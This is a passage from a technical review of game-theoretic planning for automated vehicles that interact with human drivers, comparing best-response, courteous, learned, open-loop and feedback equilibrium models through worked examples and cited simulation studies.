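The person's cost is lowest when $2(v-3) + u = 0$, so her best response is $v = 3 - u/2$. She backs off by half a unit for every unit the robot's assertiveness increases.

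A robot that treats her as an obstacle predicts she will drive at her preferred value of 3, and chooses $u = 1.5$. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose 2. A robot that leads substitutes her response into its own cost, which becomes $u^2/2 - 3u + 9$. It then chooses $u = 3$, and she responds by slowing to 1.5. The table shows the robot's cost for each plan against three kinds of people.

| Person | Obstacle plan, $u = 1.5$ | Nash plan, $u = 2$ | Leader plan, $u = 3$ |
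|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot, $v = 3$ | 6.75 | 7 | 9 |
| Plays the Nash action, $v = 2$ | 5.25 | 5 | 6 |
| Responds, $v = 3 - u/2$ | 5.625 | 5 | 4.5 |

Each of the three plans has the lowest cost only when the person behaves as that plan assumes. The leader plan has both the lowest and the highest cost in the table. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the person responding to it and $1-p$ to the person ignoring it, the leader plan has the lowest expected cost only when $p$ is above 80%. The obstacle plan is best when $p$ is below about 29%, and the Nash plan is best in between.

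A person may drive at 3 because she is inattentive, or because she assumes the robot will respond to her and plans as the leader. If both drivers try to lead, each incurs a loss of 9.

The influence term accounts for the whole difference between the Nash plan and the leader plan. The derivative of the robot's cost is

$$\frac{dJ_R}{du} = \big[2(u-3) + v\big] + \big[u \times (-\tfrac{1}{2})\big]$$

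At $u = 2$ and $v = 2$, the first bracket is zero, so a robot that leaves out the second bracket stops there, at the Nash plan. With the second bracket included, the derivative is −1, so driving more assertively still lowers the robot's cost. The two brackets cancel only at $u = 3$.

Moving from the Nash plan to the leader plan lowers the robot's cost from 5 to 4.5 but raises the person's from 5 to 6.75. The outcome is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because once she has backed off to 1.5, the robot could reduce its cost from 4.5 to about 3.94 by easing back to 2.25. The equilibrium gap is therefore about 0.56.

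How much the robot gains by leading depends on how readily she responds. If she cared five times as much about driving at 3, so that her cost was $5(v-3)^2 + uv$, she would reduce $v$ by only a tenth of a unit for each unit of $u$. The leader plan would then be about 1.67, close to the obstacle plan.

### Testing the model on drivers

Sadigh and her co-authors tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, two women and eight men, each with at least two years' experience. They drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the automated car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. The experimental condition added a reward for having a particular effect on the human driver, but the researchers did not specify how the car should do this.

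| What the extra reward favoured | What the car did | Change in the participants' driving | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower speed for the human driver | Merged in front of her | They drove more slowly | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| A position further left, or further right | Blocked two lanes | They moved to the intended side | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| The human driver crossing an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More of them went first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

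The p-values give the probability of differences at least this large if the extra reward had no effect. In the lane experiment, the leftward and rightward conditions also each differed significantly from the control.

These results are good evidence that a car can use the model to shift people's driving in a chosen direction, but weaker evidence that the model predicts people accurately. In Sadigh's experiments on speed and lane position, participants' driving shifted in the same direction as that of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly, but did not match it. Braking when a car pulls in front is consistent with the best-response model, but also with a simple habit of braking for obstacles.

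Dragan describes the study's baseline as a car that treats the driver as an obstacle, but in Sadigh's account the two conditions differ in what the car is rewarded for, so the study did not directly compare models of the person. The control car had no reason to slow the driver down, and its slowing her less does not show that a car using another model would have failed at the same task. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the research, does report that a car planning with the best-response model is more efficient than one that treats the person as a moving obstacle.

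Sadigh acknowledges that the study used a simple simulator, and that a car on a real road would need a longer horizon and better models of different drivers. She considers the restriction to one human driver a bigger limitation, because it is unclear how to formulate the problem when several drivers also react to one another. Lazar and colleagues, who used the same planner in simulated traffic, found the nested optimisation too demanding to extend, so each of their automated cars accounted for its influence on one driver and treated everyone else's actions as fixed.

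### A plan the driver cannot see

The model assumes that the driver responds to the car's whole plan, but a real driver can see only the car's movements. Suppose the car intends to hold its lane for half a second and then cut in. The modeled driver may start braking immediately, while a real driver starts only after she notices the car moving over. If she takes a second to notice and react, and the car plans one second ahead, she starts braking after the plan has ended.

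Suppose that in the two-driver example the robot has been driving cautiously at 1.5 and the person has settled at her best response, 2.25. The robot then switches to 3, but because of this delay she stays at 2.25 until the next round. The robot's cost is 6.75 in the first round and 4.5 in the second. The total, 11.25, equals its cost for two more rounds of cautious driving, so the robot benefits from switching only from the third round onwards. On a road, the first round may be the one that matters, and later researchers traced collisions in simulated driving to the influence term.

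Sadigh replies that the horizon is short enough for the driver to extrapolate the car's course. Lazar and colleagues add that frequent replanning keeps the approximation close to observed behaviour. Both replies are reasonable for smooth manoeuvres, such as a gradual drift towards the next lane, where the driver can predict the rest of the movement from its first part. They are less convincing for abrupt manoeuvres, where the plan depends on a reaction to something that has not happened yet.

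The model also leaves out the driver's attempts to change the robot car's behaviour. A real driver may speed up to close a gap because she expects the car to give way. Sadigh concedes that the model would not work well in adversarial situations and offers it for everyday ones.

### Putting courtesy into the robot's objective

A car that plans with the influence term can cut people off because doing so increases its reward. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that selfish objectives caused little trouble while cars just kept out of people's way. Once cars could exploit people's reactions, they started cutting in and inching forward at intersections to go first. Choosing the right objective therefore matters more when the car has a better model of the person. Sadigh had a related problem in later experiments, where the car's ordinary reward function sometimes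 led it dangerously close to the human's vehicle and even into collisions.

Sun and colleagues keep the best-response model and change what the robot minimises:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\big\{0,\; C_H(\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big\}$$

The first term is the robot's own cost. The second is the inconvenience it causes, measured as the increase in the person's cost over an alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much this matters. The robot gets no credit for making her better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They consider three alternatives:

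- The robot is not on the road at all.
- The robot does whatever would help the person most.
- The robot carries on as it was.

The choice of alternative matters when the person would have had to slow down anyway. In one simulation, a person wants to turn right while the robot approaches from her left. If the alternative is that the robot keeps its current speed, she would have had to wait, so the robot adds no inconvenience by going first. Under either of the other two alternatives, the robot slows down and lets her turn.

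The two-driver example shows the same difference. If the alternative is an empty road and $\lambda_c = 0.5$, the leader plan falls from 3 to 2, the same as the Nash plan. At $\lambda_c = 1$ it falls to zero, so the robot gives way completely. If the alternative is that the robot carries on at 2, the plan is still 2 at $\lambda_c = 1$. The courteous plan of 2 also reduces the robot's cost from 9 to 7 if the robot has mispredicted the person and she ignores its plan, but raises it from 4.5 to 5 if she responds as predicted.

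In Sun and colleagues' simulations of a lane change, the robot left a larger gap as the courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ increased, until the person could keep her speed. When she started slightly faster, the courteous robot slowed down and merged behind her. These simulations show that the formula works as intended. Their test on NGSIM, a dataset of recorded human driving, is more informative. Adding courtesy to a model of drivers brought its predicted trajectories significantly closer to the real ones. Real drivers seem to give some weight to the inconvenience they cause, which is evidence against the best-response model's assumption that drivers are selfish.

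Sun and colleagues' solution method may remove part of the influence they set out to control. It alternates between the players, optimising one player's actions while holding the other's fixed. If each step minimises that player's own cost, the procedure omits the influence term. In the two-driver example without courtesy, the robot's plan moves from 3 to 2.25, then to about 2.06, and finally to the Nash plan of 2.

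A courtesy term also depends on correct assumptions about what bothers people. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, object that researchers mostly judge such controllers on measures like collision avoidance and largely overlook the human driver's side of the interaction. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) did examine that side, using virtual reality to compare three cars at intersections where it was unclear who should yield. Drivers had a better experience with the car whose responses to their behaviour were based on data from human drivers than with the cars that always or never yielded. If drivers cared only about delay, the car that always yielded should have done best.

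Some researchers want cars to influence drivers to benefit traffic as a whole. Lazar and colleagues use the nested optimisation to make people change lanes so that automated cars can travel close together in platoons, fitting more vehicles on the road. They prove that the best arrangement holds at most twice as many vehicles as the worst assignment of vehicles to lanes. With the best lane assignment, reordering the vehicles adds at most 20% on a three-lane road. Reaching either limit would require vehicles of zero length with no gaps inside a platoon, so real gains would be smaller. A designer would have to weigh these gains against the inconvenience to drivers whom the cars move aside and the possibility that drivers who meet such cars every day learn not to yield.

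### Learning how people respond

Another way to improve the model is to predict a probability distribution over the person's responses instead of a single best response. Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that people in the same situation often do very different things. A driver who wants to change lanes may speed up and pass in front of the car beside her, or brake and let it go first. The best-response planner picks one and ignores the other. Inverse reinforcement learning can yield a distribution over actions, but Schmerling and colleagues note that Sadigh and her co-authors use that distribution only to fit the driver's reward, not when the car plans.

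Even a fairly unlikely response can change the best plan. In the crossing game, a robot that goes gains 3 if the person yields and loses 10 if she also goes. Suppose that when the robot yields, she goes 90% of the time, which gives the robot an average payoff of 0.9. Going is then worse than yielding if the chance that she also goes is more than about 16%. A planner that predicts only her best response treats that chance as zero.

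Schmerling and colleagues learned the distribution from data. Pairs of people drove in a simulator and had to swap lanes before the road divided, with no rule for who should pass first. The researchers used 1,105 of these encounters to train a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates samples of what a person might do next. The network uses the history of the encounter to pick up signs of the driver's style or mood. It also takes in the actions the robot is considering, so it can predict how the driver would react to each one.

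The planner looks 1.5 seconds ahead. It samples many possible human responses to each candidate sequence of robot actions, then executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest average cost. On a graphics processor, it simulates nearly 100,000 human responses every 0.3 seconds. Because the planner uses sampling instead of a gradient, the person's response doesn't have to be differentiable, and the planner can handle sudden switches between braking and speeding up.

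The researchers also tested the planner with people driving in the simulator. They acknowledge that their lane-swapping task may not need such powerful tools, and that learning responses directly requires much more data than fitting a reward function. A reward function can also predict behavior in situations the data do not cover, provided that the driver still wants the same things, while a learned distribution has little basis for predicting behavior in those situations.

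Data from human drivers may also lead the robot to overestimate its influence, because those drivers were reacting to each other. Suppose half of all drivers are about to yield, and drivers who want to merge can often tell from a glance that the simulator does not record. They merge 90% of the time when the other driver is about to yield and 10% of the time when she is not. The other driver therefore yields in 90% of the recorded merges. A network trained on these data would predict the same rate for a robot that merges without seeing the glance, but only half the drivers would yield. Giving the network the history of the encounter helps only if that history contains the relevant cue. Trials in which a robot car chose its manoeuvres at random would reveal its real influence, but researchers could safely run them only in a simulator.

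## Choosing between fixed plans and policies that react

Under any model of the person, the robot can follow either a fixed, open-loop plan or a feedback policy, which reacts to what happens. For a robot alone in a predictable world, both lead to the same behaviour. When a person is also making decisions, the two generally lead to different equilibria, even if nothing unexpected happens. Feedback equilibria take far more computation to find, so designers often use open-loop plans and replan frequently, or solve for a feedback policy only in a simplified version of the game.

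### Why the difference needs two players

Suppose a robot is the only decision-maker and knows exactly how its actions change the state. Its best plan passes through a known series of states. From each state, the rest of the plan must be optimal, or the robot could improve the plan by replacing its ending. The best feedback policy therefore chooses the same actions at those states, and it does better than the plan only if something pushes the robot off the expected path.

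This argument fails with two players because a best response depends on what the robot assumes will stay the same. In an open-loop equilibrium, the robot treats the person's *actions* as fixed, so it assumes she will do the same thing even if it brakes later than planned. In a feedback equilibrium, it treats her *policy* as fixed. Braking later changes the state, and her policy may then produce a different action. Because the robot accounts for that reaction, it can benefit from changes that would not help it against a fixed plan.

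### A two-step example

In this constructed example, a robot and a person share a job. The amount of work left is $x$, which starts at 1. In each of two steps the robot adds $u$ and the person adds $v$, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + v_t$. Both want the final amount to be close to zero, and each pays for their own actions:

$$J_R = x_2^2 + u_0^2 + u_1^2, \qquad J_H = x_2^2 + v_0^2 + v_1^2$$

The useful actions are negative, since they reduce $x$. Their size is the player's effort.

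If the players minimised their total cost, each would put in an effort of $2/9$ at every step. That would leave $x_2 = 1/9$, and each player's cost would be $1/9$, or about 0.111.

In the open-loop equilibrium, the robot treats $v_0$ and $v_1$ as fixed. Effort at either step then reduces $x_2$ by the same amount, so the robot's best response is $u_0 = u_1 = -x_2$. By symmetry, the person's best response is $v_0 = v_1 = -x_2$. Substituting all four actions gives $x_2 = 1 - 4x_2$, so $x_2 = 1/5$ and each player's cost is $3/25$, or 0.120. This is higher than 0.111 because each player ignores how much their effort helps the other.

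The feedback equilibrium has to be worked out backwards. At the second step, each player again chooses $-x_2$, which gives $x_2 = x_1/3$. From that point on, each pays $x_1^2/9 + x_1^2/9 = 2x_1^2/9$. At the first step the robot therefore minimises

$$u_0^2 + \tfrac{2}{9}(1 + u_0 + v_0)^2$$

which gives $u_0 = -\tfrac{2}{9}x_1$. The person does the same, so $x_1 = 1 - \tfrac{4}{9}x_1 = 9/13$. Each player's effort is $2/13$ at the first step and $3/13$ at the second, and the cost to each is $22/169$, or about 0.130.

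Each player holds back early because the other will make up for part of it. If the robot leaves a little more work after the first step, the person will do a third of the extra work, so the robot's penalty for leaving it is only two-thirds of what it would be against a fixed plan. Both players reason this way, so in this example the feedback equilibrium leaves both worse off than fixed plans would, even though it is the more exact solution when players can react.

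Many real encounters fall between the two cases. S K, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* that people and robots often observe only some of the other players at a given moment. Their method handles pairs in which only one player observes the other, provided everyone knows from the start who will observe whom. The last row of the table applies this idea to the example. Only the robot can see $x_1$, and the person must fix both her actions in advance.

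| Solution | Robot's effort at each step | Person's effort at each step | Robot's cost | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 0.222, 0.222 | 0.222, 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.200, 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 0.154, 0.231 | 0.154, 0.231 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Only the robot can react | 0.222, 0.222 | 0.111, 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.111 |

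The robot's ability to react hurts it more than it helps. The person knows that the robot will do half of any extra work she leaves after the first step, so she does little in that step. A robot that has good sensors and adjusts its actions to help people could have this problem with anyone who learns to rely on it.

The robot cannot credibly promise to keep to its open-loop plan, even if the promise would leave it better off. If the person did nothing at the first step, $x_1$ would be 0.8 instead of 0.6. The robot would then minimise its own cost with an effort of 0.3, not the planned 0.2, even if it expected her to return to her plan. Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, note that feedback equilibria rule out such promises. The policies in a feedback equilibrium must form an equilibrium from every state the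 game could reach. Open-loop equilibria need not have this property, which is called strong time consistency.

Frequent replanning doesn't turn an open-loop equilibrium into a feedback equilibrium. If both players compute an open-loop equilibrium, act, and compute a new one from $x_1 = 0.6$, each again puts in 0.2 and still has a cost of 0.120. The robot can now react at the second step, but it chose its first action as if the person could not. If she foresees this and puts in only 0.154 at first, her cost falls to 0.116 and the robot's rises to 0.133. The choice between 0.154 and 0.2 is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player has a lower cost with 0.154 whatever the other does, yet both have lower costs if both choose 0.2 than if both choose 0.154.

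### How far apart the equilibria can be

The feedback equilibrium is not always worse. *To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) observes that it often captures more complex interactions, and Li and colleagues give an example where this matters. One player wants to bring a second to a target point, while the second wants to catch the first. Each controls only its own movement and is penalized for moving. The dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, so a computer can find both the open-loop and feedback equilibria exactly. Li and colleagues plot the resulting paths, which clearly differ, but do not report by how much.

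The paths differ because the first player's cost depends on the second player's position and on the first player's own effort. In an open-loop equilibrium, the second player's movements are fixed, so the first player can't affect them and stays still. In a feedback equilibrium, the second player will follow the first, so the first player moves towards the target to draw the second player there.

In a smaller version of the game, both players start 1 metre from the target on a straight line and have two moves, with costs counted after each move. Neither player moves in the open-loop equilibrium, but in the feedback equilibrium the follower ends about 0.71 metres from the target. The leader's cost falls from 2 to about 1.26, while the follower's rises only from 0 to about 0.08. A robot meant to guide someone through a building would have no reason to set off in an open-loop Nash equilibrium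 of this game. It needs either a policy-based model of the person or the leader's role in the best-response model, where the person adapts to a plan the robot has already fixed.

A wrong assumption about reactions can also distort what a robot learns about people's aims. An open-loop model leaves out the follower's reaction, so it could explain the leader's luring movement only by giving the leader its own reason to visit the target. In simulated driving where one vehicle guides another into a lane, Li and colleagues compared a method that infers objectives under the feedback assumption with one that assumes open-loop plans. The feedback method inferred objectives that predicted the vehicles' paths more accurately, including from new starting positions. The data came from a feedback equilibrium, so the test shows how much a wrong assumption reduces accuracy but not which assumption fits people.

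Fixed plans and reactive policies can lead to the same outcome when the players' interests are exactly opposed. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) states that if such a game has both a strongly unique feedback equilibrium and an open-loop equilibrium, they produce the same path. An open-loop equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players are allowed to use policies, and in these games a given player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. A robot that prepares for the worst a person could do may therefore lose little by planning in open loop. But the result depends on uniqueness, which designers usually can't establish for games with realistic dynamics.

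Cohen and Jian (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games*, give a bound for games with many players. Each player's movements depend only on its own state, action and random disturbances, so the players affect one another only through their costs. Cohen and Jian start from a reference game in which each player's cost is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's position. No player's best action then depends on where the others are, and the two equilibria coincide exactly. They then add small interactions of size $\varepsilon_N$, where $N$ is the number of players, and prove that the mean-square difference between the two equilibria is at most

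$$K N^3 \varepsilon_N^2$$

The constant $K$ can depend on the length of the game but not on $N$. If $\varepsilon_N$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N^2$, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so the bound for 100 players is a tenth of the bound for 10. The result also requires that $N$ be large enough and that the terms for other players' positions in the reference game shrink at least as fast as $1/N$.

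These conditions rarely hold for a robot among people. A cost for getting too close to someone depends on both positions together, so it is part of the interaction that must become small. But a pedestrian avoids the nearest person just as strongly in a crowd of 100 as in a crowd of 10. For one robot and one person, the theorem gives no useful number, because it applies only to large groups and leaves $K$ unspecified.

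### When two racing cars make different assumptions

*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) compares planning methods in simulated races between two cars. The faster car, with a top speed of 40 metres per second, started 50 metres behind a car limited to 30. Each car either assumed the other would keep its speed and direction, or used a solver that approximates an open-loop or a feedback equilibrium near one trajectory. Both cars replanned as they drove. The researchers ran 260 simulations for each pairing of methods. The table gives the collision rate and the average time the faster car took to overtake when both cars gave the same weight to avoiding collisions.

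| Leading car | Trailing car forecasts | Trailing car uses open-loop equilibrium | Trailing car uses feedback equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 10.8%, 8.2 s | 9.6%, 7.1 s | 12.7%, 6.9 s |
| Uses open-loop equilibrium | 0.4%, 8.6 s | 0%, 7.9 s | 10.6%, 7.2 s |
| Uses feedback equilibrium | 0.4%, 8.8 s | 1.9%, 7.6 s | 0%, 7.1 s |

Cars that used the same kind of equilibrium never collided. When the leading car used an equilibrium over fixed plans and the trailing car used one over policies that react, they collided about as often as two cars that only forecast each other's movement. An equilibrium planner can therefore lose its safety advantage if the other driver's assumptions differ, even when both cars replan.

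When the trailing car gave collisions ten times as much weight, the collision rate for the same pairing fell to 0.4%. The leading car could exploit the trailing car's caution. A trailing car that relied on forecasts took 9.3 seconds to pass a leading car that did the same, 10.9 seconds to pass one using open-loop equilibria, and 14.4 seconds to pass one using feedback equilibria. The leading car using feedback equilibria sometimes blocked it.

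An earlier test suggests the opposite. Rowold (2023), in *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios*, computed a single plan for one racing situation and found that the open-loop solution was to block, while the feedback solution was to give way. When he started the open-loop solver from the feedback solution, it stopped after one iteration and returned the same outcome. The game probably has several equilibria, so the solver's starting point may explain some of the apparent effect of the information structure. The 2024 comparison is stronger because it covers many starting positions, but it uses the same family of solver and no human drivers. It shows that mismatched assumptions can be dangerous, but not which assumption suits people.

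### Using a coarse policy to guide a detailed plan

A designer can keep some of the benefits of feedback without solving the full game. The robot makes a short open-loop plan and adds an *end value*, an estimate of what it will gain or lose after the plan ends. If the estimate comes from a feedback equilibrium, it accounts for later reactions.

In the two-step example, the players' choices depend heavily on this estimate. If both players plan only the first step but add the correct later cost, $2x_1^2/9$, each chooses the feedback effort of $2/13$. If they leave the later cost out, neither makes any effort. If they use $x_1^2$, as though the game ended there, each puts in $1/3$, which is too much. Benenati and Grammatico (2026), in *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities*, derive a receding-horizon controller that reproduces the feedback equilibrium of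 an endless game when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and there are no constraints. Driving doesn't meet those conditions, so a planner for driving has to approximate the cost beyond its horizon.

Fisac and colleagues obtain the approximation from their simplified highway game. Their long-range, or strategic, planner divides its 5-second horizon into ten steps of 0.5 seconds. Its three-variable version uses the distance between the cars along the road, the automated car's sideways position and the cars' relative speed. The short-range, or tactical, planner divides its half-second horizon into five steps of 0.1 seconds.

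The long-range planner works backwards from the end of the 5 seconds, where it sets both players' future values to zero. At each earlier step $k$ and each grid point $s$, it does the following:

1. For every pair of actions, it adds the driver's immediate reward to her stored value at the next state $s'$:

$$Q_H(s, a_R, a_H) = r_H(s, a_R, a_H) + V_H^{k+1}(s')$$

2. It converts these totals into the probability of each action by a Boltzmann-rational driver who can see the car's current action:

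$$P(a_H \mid s, a_R) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_H(s, a_R, a_H)\big)$$

3. It averages the car's rewards over the driver's possible actions:

$$Q_R(s, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} P(a_H \mid s, a_R)\,\big[r_R(s, a_R, a_H) + V_R^{k+1}(s')\big]$$

4. It picks the car's best action and stores the resulting values for both players, ready for step $k-1$.

In this constructed example of one grid point, the car can pull in or wait. If it pulls in and the driver brakes, her total is 2 and the car's is 4. If she keeps her speed, her total is 0 and the car's is −20. Waiting gives the car 1 whatever she does. With $\beta = 1$, the model predicts an 88% chance that she brakes, so pulling in is worth about 1.1 to the car, slightly more than waiting. With $\beta = 0.25$, the chance is only 62% and pulling in is worth about −5.1, so the car waits.

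The solution is a leader-follower equilibrium, but the car leads for only half a second at a time. The driver sees the car's current action but not its planned actions for the next 5 seconds, and both can respond to the new state at the next step. This removes much of the unrealistic foresight in the best-response model, where the driver knows the car's whole plan.

The automated car stores $V_R$ in a table and adds the value at the end of its detailed half-second plan to the rewards collected along the way. It executes the first 0.1 seconds of that plan, never the coarse actions, and then plans again. A position that looks poor over the next half second, such as a slower lane, can score well if it leads to a successful overtaking manoeuvre.

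### Merging and overtaking in simulation

Fisac and colleagues compared the short-range planner alone with the combined planner on a simulated two-lane highway. Both cars' objectives favored the left lane. The automated car's objective also favored driving slightly faster than the human-driven car and being in front of it.

| Manoeuvre | Automated car's starting position | Short-range planner alone | Combined planner |
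|---|---|---|---|
| Easy merge | Ahead, in the right lane | Merged slowly | Merged quickly |
| Hard merge | Behind, in the right lane | Passed but stayed in the right lane | Passed and merged in front |
| Overtaking | Behind, in the same lane | Sped up, then braked and stayed behind | Passed and returned to the left lane |

In the overtaking test, the three-variable version passed on the right and reached 39.94 metres per second, almost 5 above its target speed. Its objective of being ahead outweighed its objective of keeping to that speed, so the manoeuvre succeeded only by the criteria its designers had set.

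Even with a two-second horizon, the short-range planner failed to overtake, whether its search started from a plan that steered fully left, fully right or straight ahead, and with or without the influence term. It predicted that the driver would adapt to the car's higher speed, but the car caused her to speed up and stayed behind her. In another test, the driver kept to 24 metres per second. The planner kept predicting that she would accelerate as hard as possible over the next second, and the car had to brake abruptly.

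Fisac and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the information structure and not just from a longer horizon. The second test supports this, since the car braked late in the expectation that the other driver would react to its plan. The first test is less convincing because the simulated driver did know the car's plan, so the planner failed even though its assumption was correct. The two planners also differed in other ways. The combined planner looked 5.5 seconds ahead, and its long-range part searched a whole grid instead of improving a single path. A cleaner experiment would compare two end values for the same 5 seconds, one from a coarse feedback game and one from a coarse open-loop game.

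The main tests left out the influence term, and the planner alternated between improving the car's plan and improving the driver's predicted response. When the researchers put the term back in the hard merge, the combined planner tried to move left before it had passed the driver, and the cars collided. The three-variable version was similarly aggressive when overtaking. In other situations the term made no difference but took substantially more computation. These results are a useful warning about the best-response model, but they come from a few manoeuvres with one simulated driver, so they don't establish how often the term would cause collisions on a road.

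The car's confidence in its model of the driver, $\beta$, also affected whether it overtook. In the long-range game, the car passed her when $\beta$ was 1 and stayed behind when it was below 0.3. The 0.3 threshold applies only to this simulation because $\beta$ multiplies the driver's rewards. If a designer doubled those rewards, a $\beta$ of 0.15 would produce the same predictions as 0.3 did.

The tests show that an end value from a coarse feedback game can change a car's behaviour and help it complete manoeuvres that a short plan misses. They don't show that the result is close to an equilibrium of the full eight-variable game, which Fisac and colleagues did not solve. They also don't show that the planner works well with human drivers, because the simulated driver optimised its own short-range plan and correctly predicted the car's next half second, and so behaved much as the short-range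 planner assumed.

### Making room in a line of trucks

*Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games* (Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues, 2019) applied the two-level method to four automated trucks travelling close together to reduce air resistance. A car overtaking them may need to cut in, for example to avoid oncoming traffic. The trucks should make room when the driver is in danger and otherwise discourage her from cutting in.

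Only the truck closest behind the car plays the game. The others use single-agent planners, and each truck passes its planned path to the one behind. The long-range game switches between two simplified models instead of using one large one. One model is for a car travelling in the left lane, and the other is for a car close to a gap between the trucks. Each has four variables, and together their grids contain about 367,000 states.

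The controller accounts for the oncoming car without adding variables. It estimates when the two cars would meet, ends the long-range game at that moment, and adds a large penalty if the human driver is still in the left lane. The recursion carries this penalty back to earlier time steps, so the truck's plan accounts for the benefit of opening a gap several seconds earlier.

Stefansson and colleagues tested the controller on a truck in a driving simulator, where a person steered the car with a keyboard. When an oncoming car approached, the two-level controller braked earlier and opened a wider gap than a controller with only the half-second plan, which waited until the driver was already merging. In a more urgent run, the truck with only the half-second plan almost hit the driver's car. Near a motorway exit, where the driver was in no danger, the two-level controller closed the gap slightly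 to discourage her from merging. If she merged anyway, both controllers made room.

In each comparison, a real person reacted to only one of the two controllers. The researchers recorded her path with the two-level controller and replayed it for the short-range one, so in the replay she was a moving obstacle whose path could not change. The game was supposed to avoid that simplification. Stefansson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour their controller, and report similar behaviour when they recorded her with the short-range controller instead. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the truck brakes earlier with the two-level controller, but weak evidence about how drivers would respond to it.

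The truck's helpfulness also depends on its objective. The researchers gave it an extra penalty for a collision between the human driver and the oncoming car. They warn that without that penalty, the truck might close the gap and block her, because its longer horizon would also let it foresee that she was about to cut in.

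## Computing an equilibrium near a starting guess

The grid-based planners for highways and truck platoons can handle only three or four variables at a time. Local methods keep all the variables and both players' objectives, but search only near one starting guess about what the robot and the person will do. They improve the guess until the plans stop changing. This can be fast enough for a moving robot, but if a game has several equilibria, the starting guess largely determines which one the robot finds.

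### Taking turns to respond

The simplest local method is iterated best response, which Sun and colleagues used for their courteous car. Before anyone moves, the software optimises each player's plan in turn while holding the other's fixed. If the two plans stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium.

In the two-driver example, each driver prefers an assertiveness of 3, and the product $uv$ adds to both costs. The robot's plan starts at 3 and moves towards the Nash plan of 2. Each full round reduces the remaining distance by three-quarters, so the error is below 0.001 after five rounds.

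Each step is a single-agent problem, so the software can reuse existing planners, as Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin (2019) point out in *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics*. They add that the procedure doesn't always converge. At best it finds a *local* Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by slightly changing its plan.

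The starting point matters more if the drivers obstruct each other more. Suppose the interaction term rises from $uv$ to $3uv$, and neither driver can choose a value below zero. The robot's best response is then

$$u = \max\big(0,\; 3 - \tfrac{3}{2}v\big)$$

and the person's has the same form. The game now has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Robot's cost | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the right of way, $u = 3$, $v = 0$ | 0 | 9 |
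| Person takes the right of way, $u = 0$, $v = 3$ | 9 | 0 |
| Even split, $u = v = 1.2$ | 7.56 | 7.56 |

Suppose the initial guess puts both drivers at 0. Whichever driver the software updates first then gets the right of way. For example, if it updates the robot first, the robot chooses 3 and the person's best response is 0. If the guess puts both drivers at 3, the driver updated first chooses 0 and the other gets the right of way. In general, the driver updated first gets the right of way if the guess for the other driver is below 1.2, and loses it if that guess is above 1.2.

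The software finds the even split only if it starts exactly there. With the weaker interaction, each driver backed off by half a unit for every unit the other added, so errors shrank. With the stronger one, each backs off by one and a half units, so an error grows by a factor of 2.25 per round until one driver reaches zero.

A real driver doesn't know which plan the software updated first. Even two automated cars with the same software could reach contradictory answers. If each starts from a guess of zero and updates its own plan first, both choose 3 and each incurs a cost of 27.

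### Iterative linear-quadratic games

Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, solve a sequence of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Each is easy to solve and approximates the real game near the current guess. Their algorithm extends a standard method for controlling a single robot, and repeats five steps:

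1. Simulate all players' current strategies to get a trajectory of states $\hat{x}$ and actions $\hat{u}_i$.
2. Replace the dynamics with a linear approximation around that trajectory, where $\delta x$ and $\delta u_i$ are small deviations from it:

$$\dot{\delta x} \approx A\,\delta x + \sum_i B_i\,\delta u_i$$

3. Replace each player's cost with a quadratic function of the same deviations.
4. Solve the resulting game backwards in time with the coupled Riccati equations. These are matrix equations in which each player's solution depends on the others'. They give every player a feedback policy:

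$$u_i = \hat{u}_i - P_i\,\delta x - \alpha_i$$

5. Replace $\alpha_i$ with $\eta\alpha_i$, where $\eta$ is a step size between 0 and 1, and start again with the new policies.

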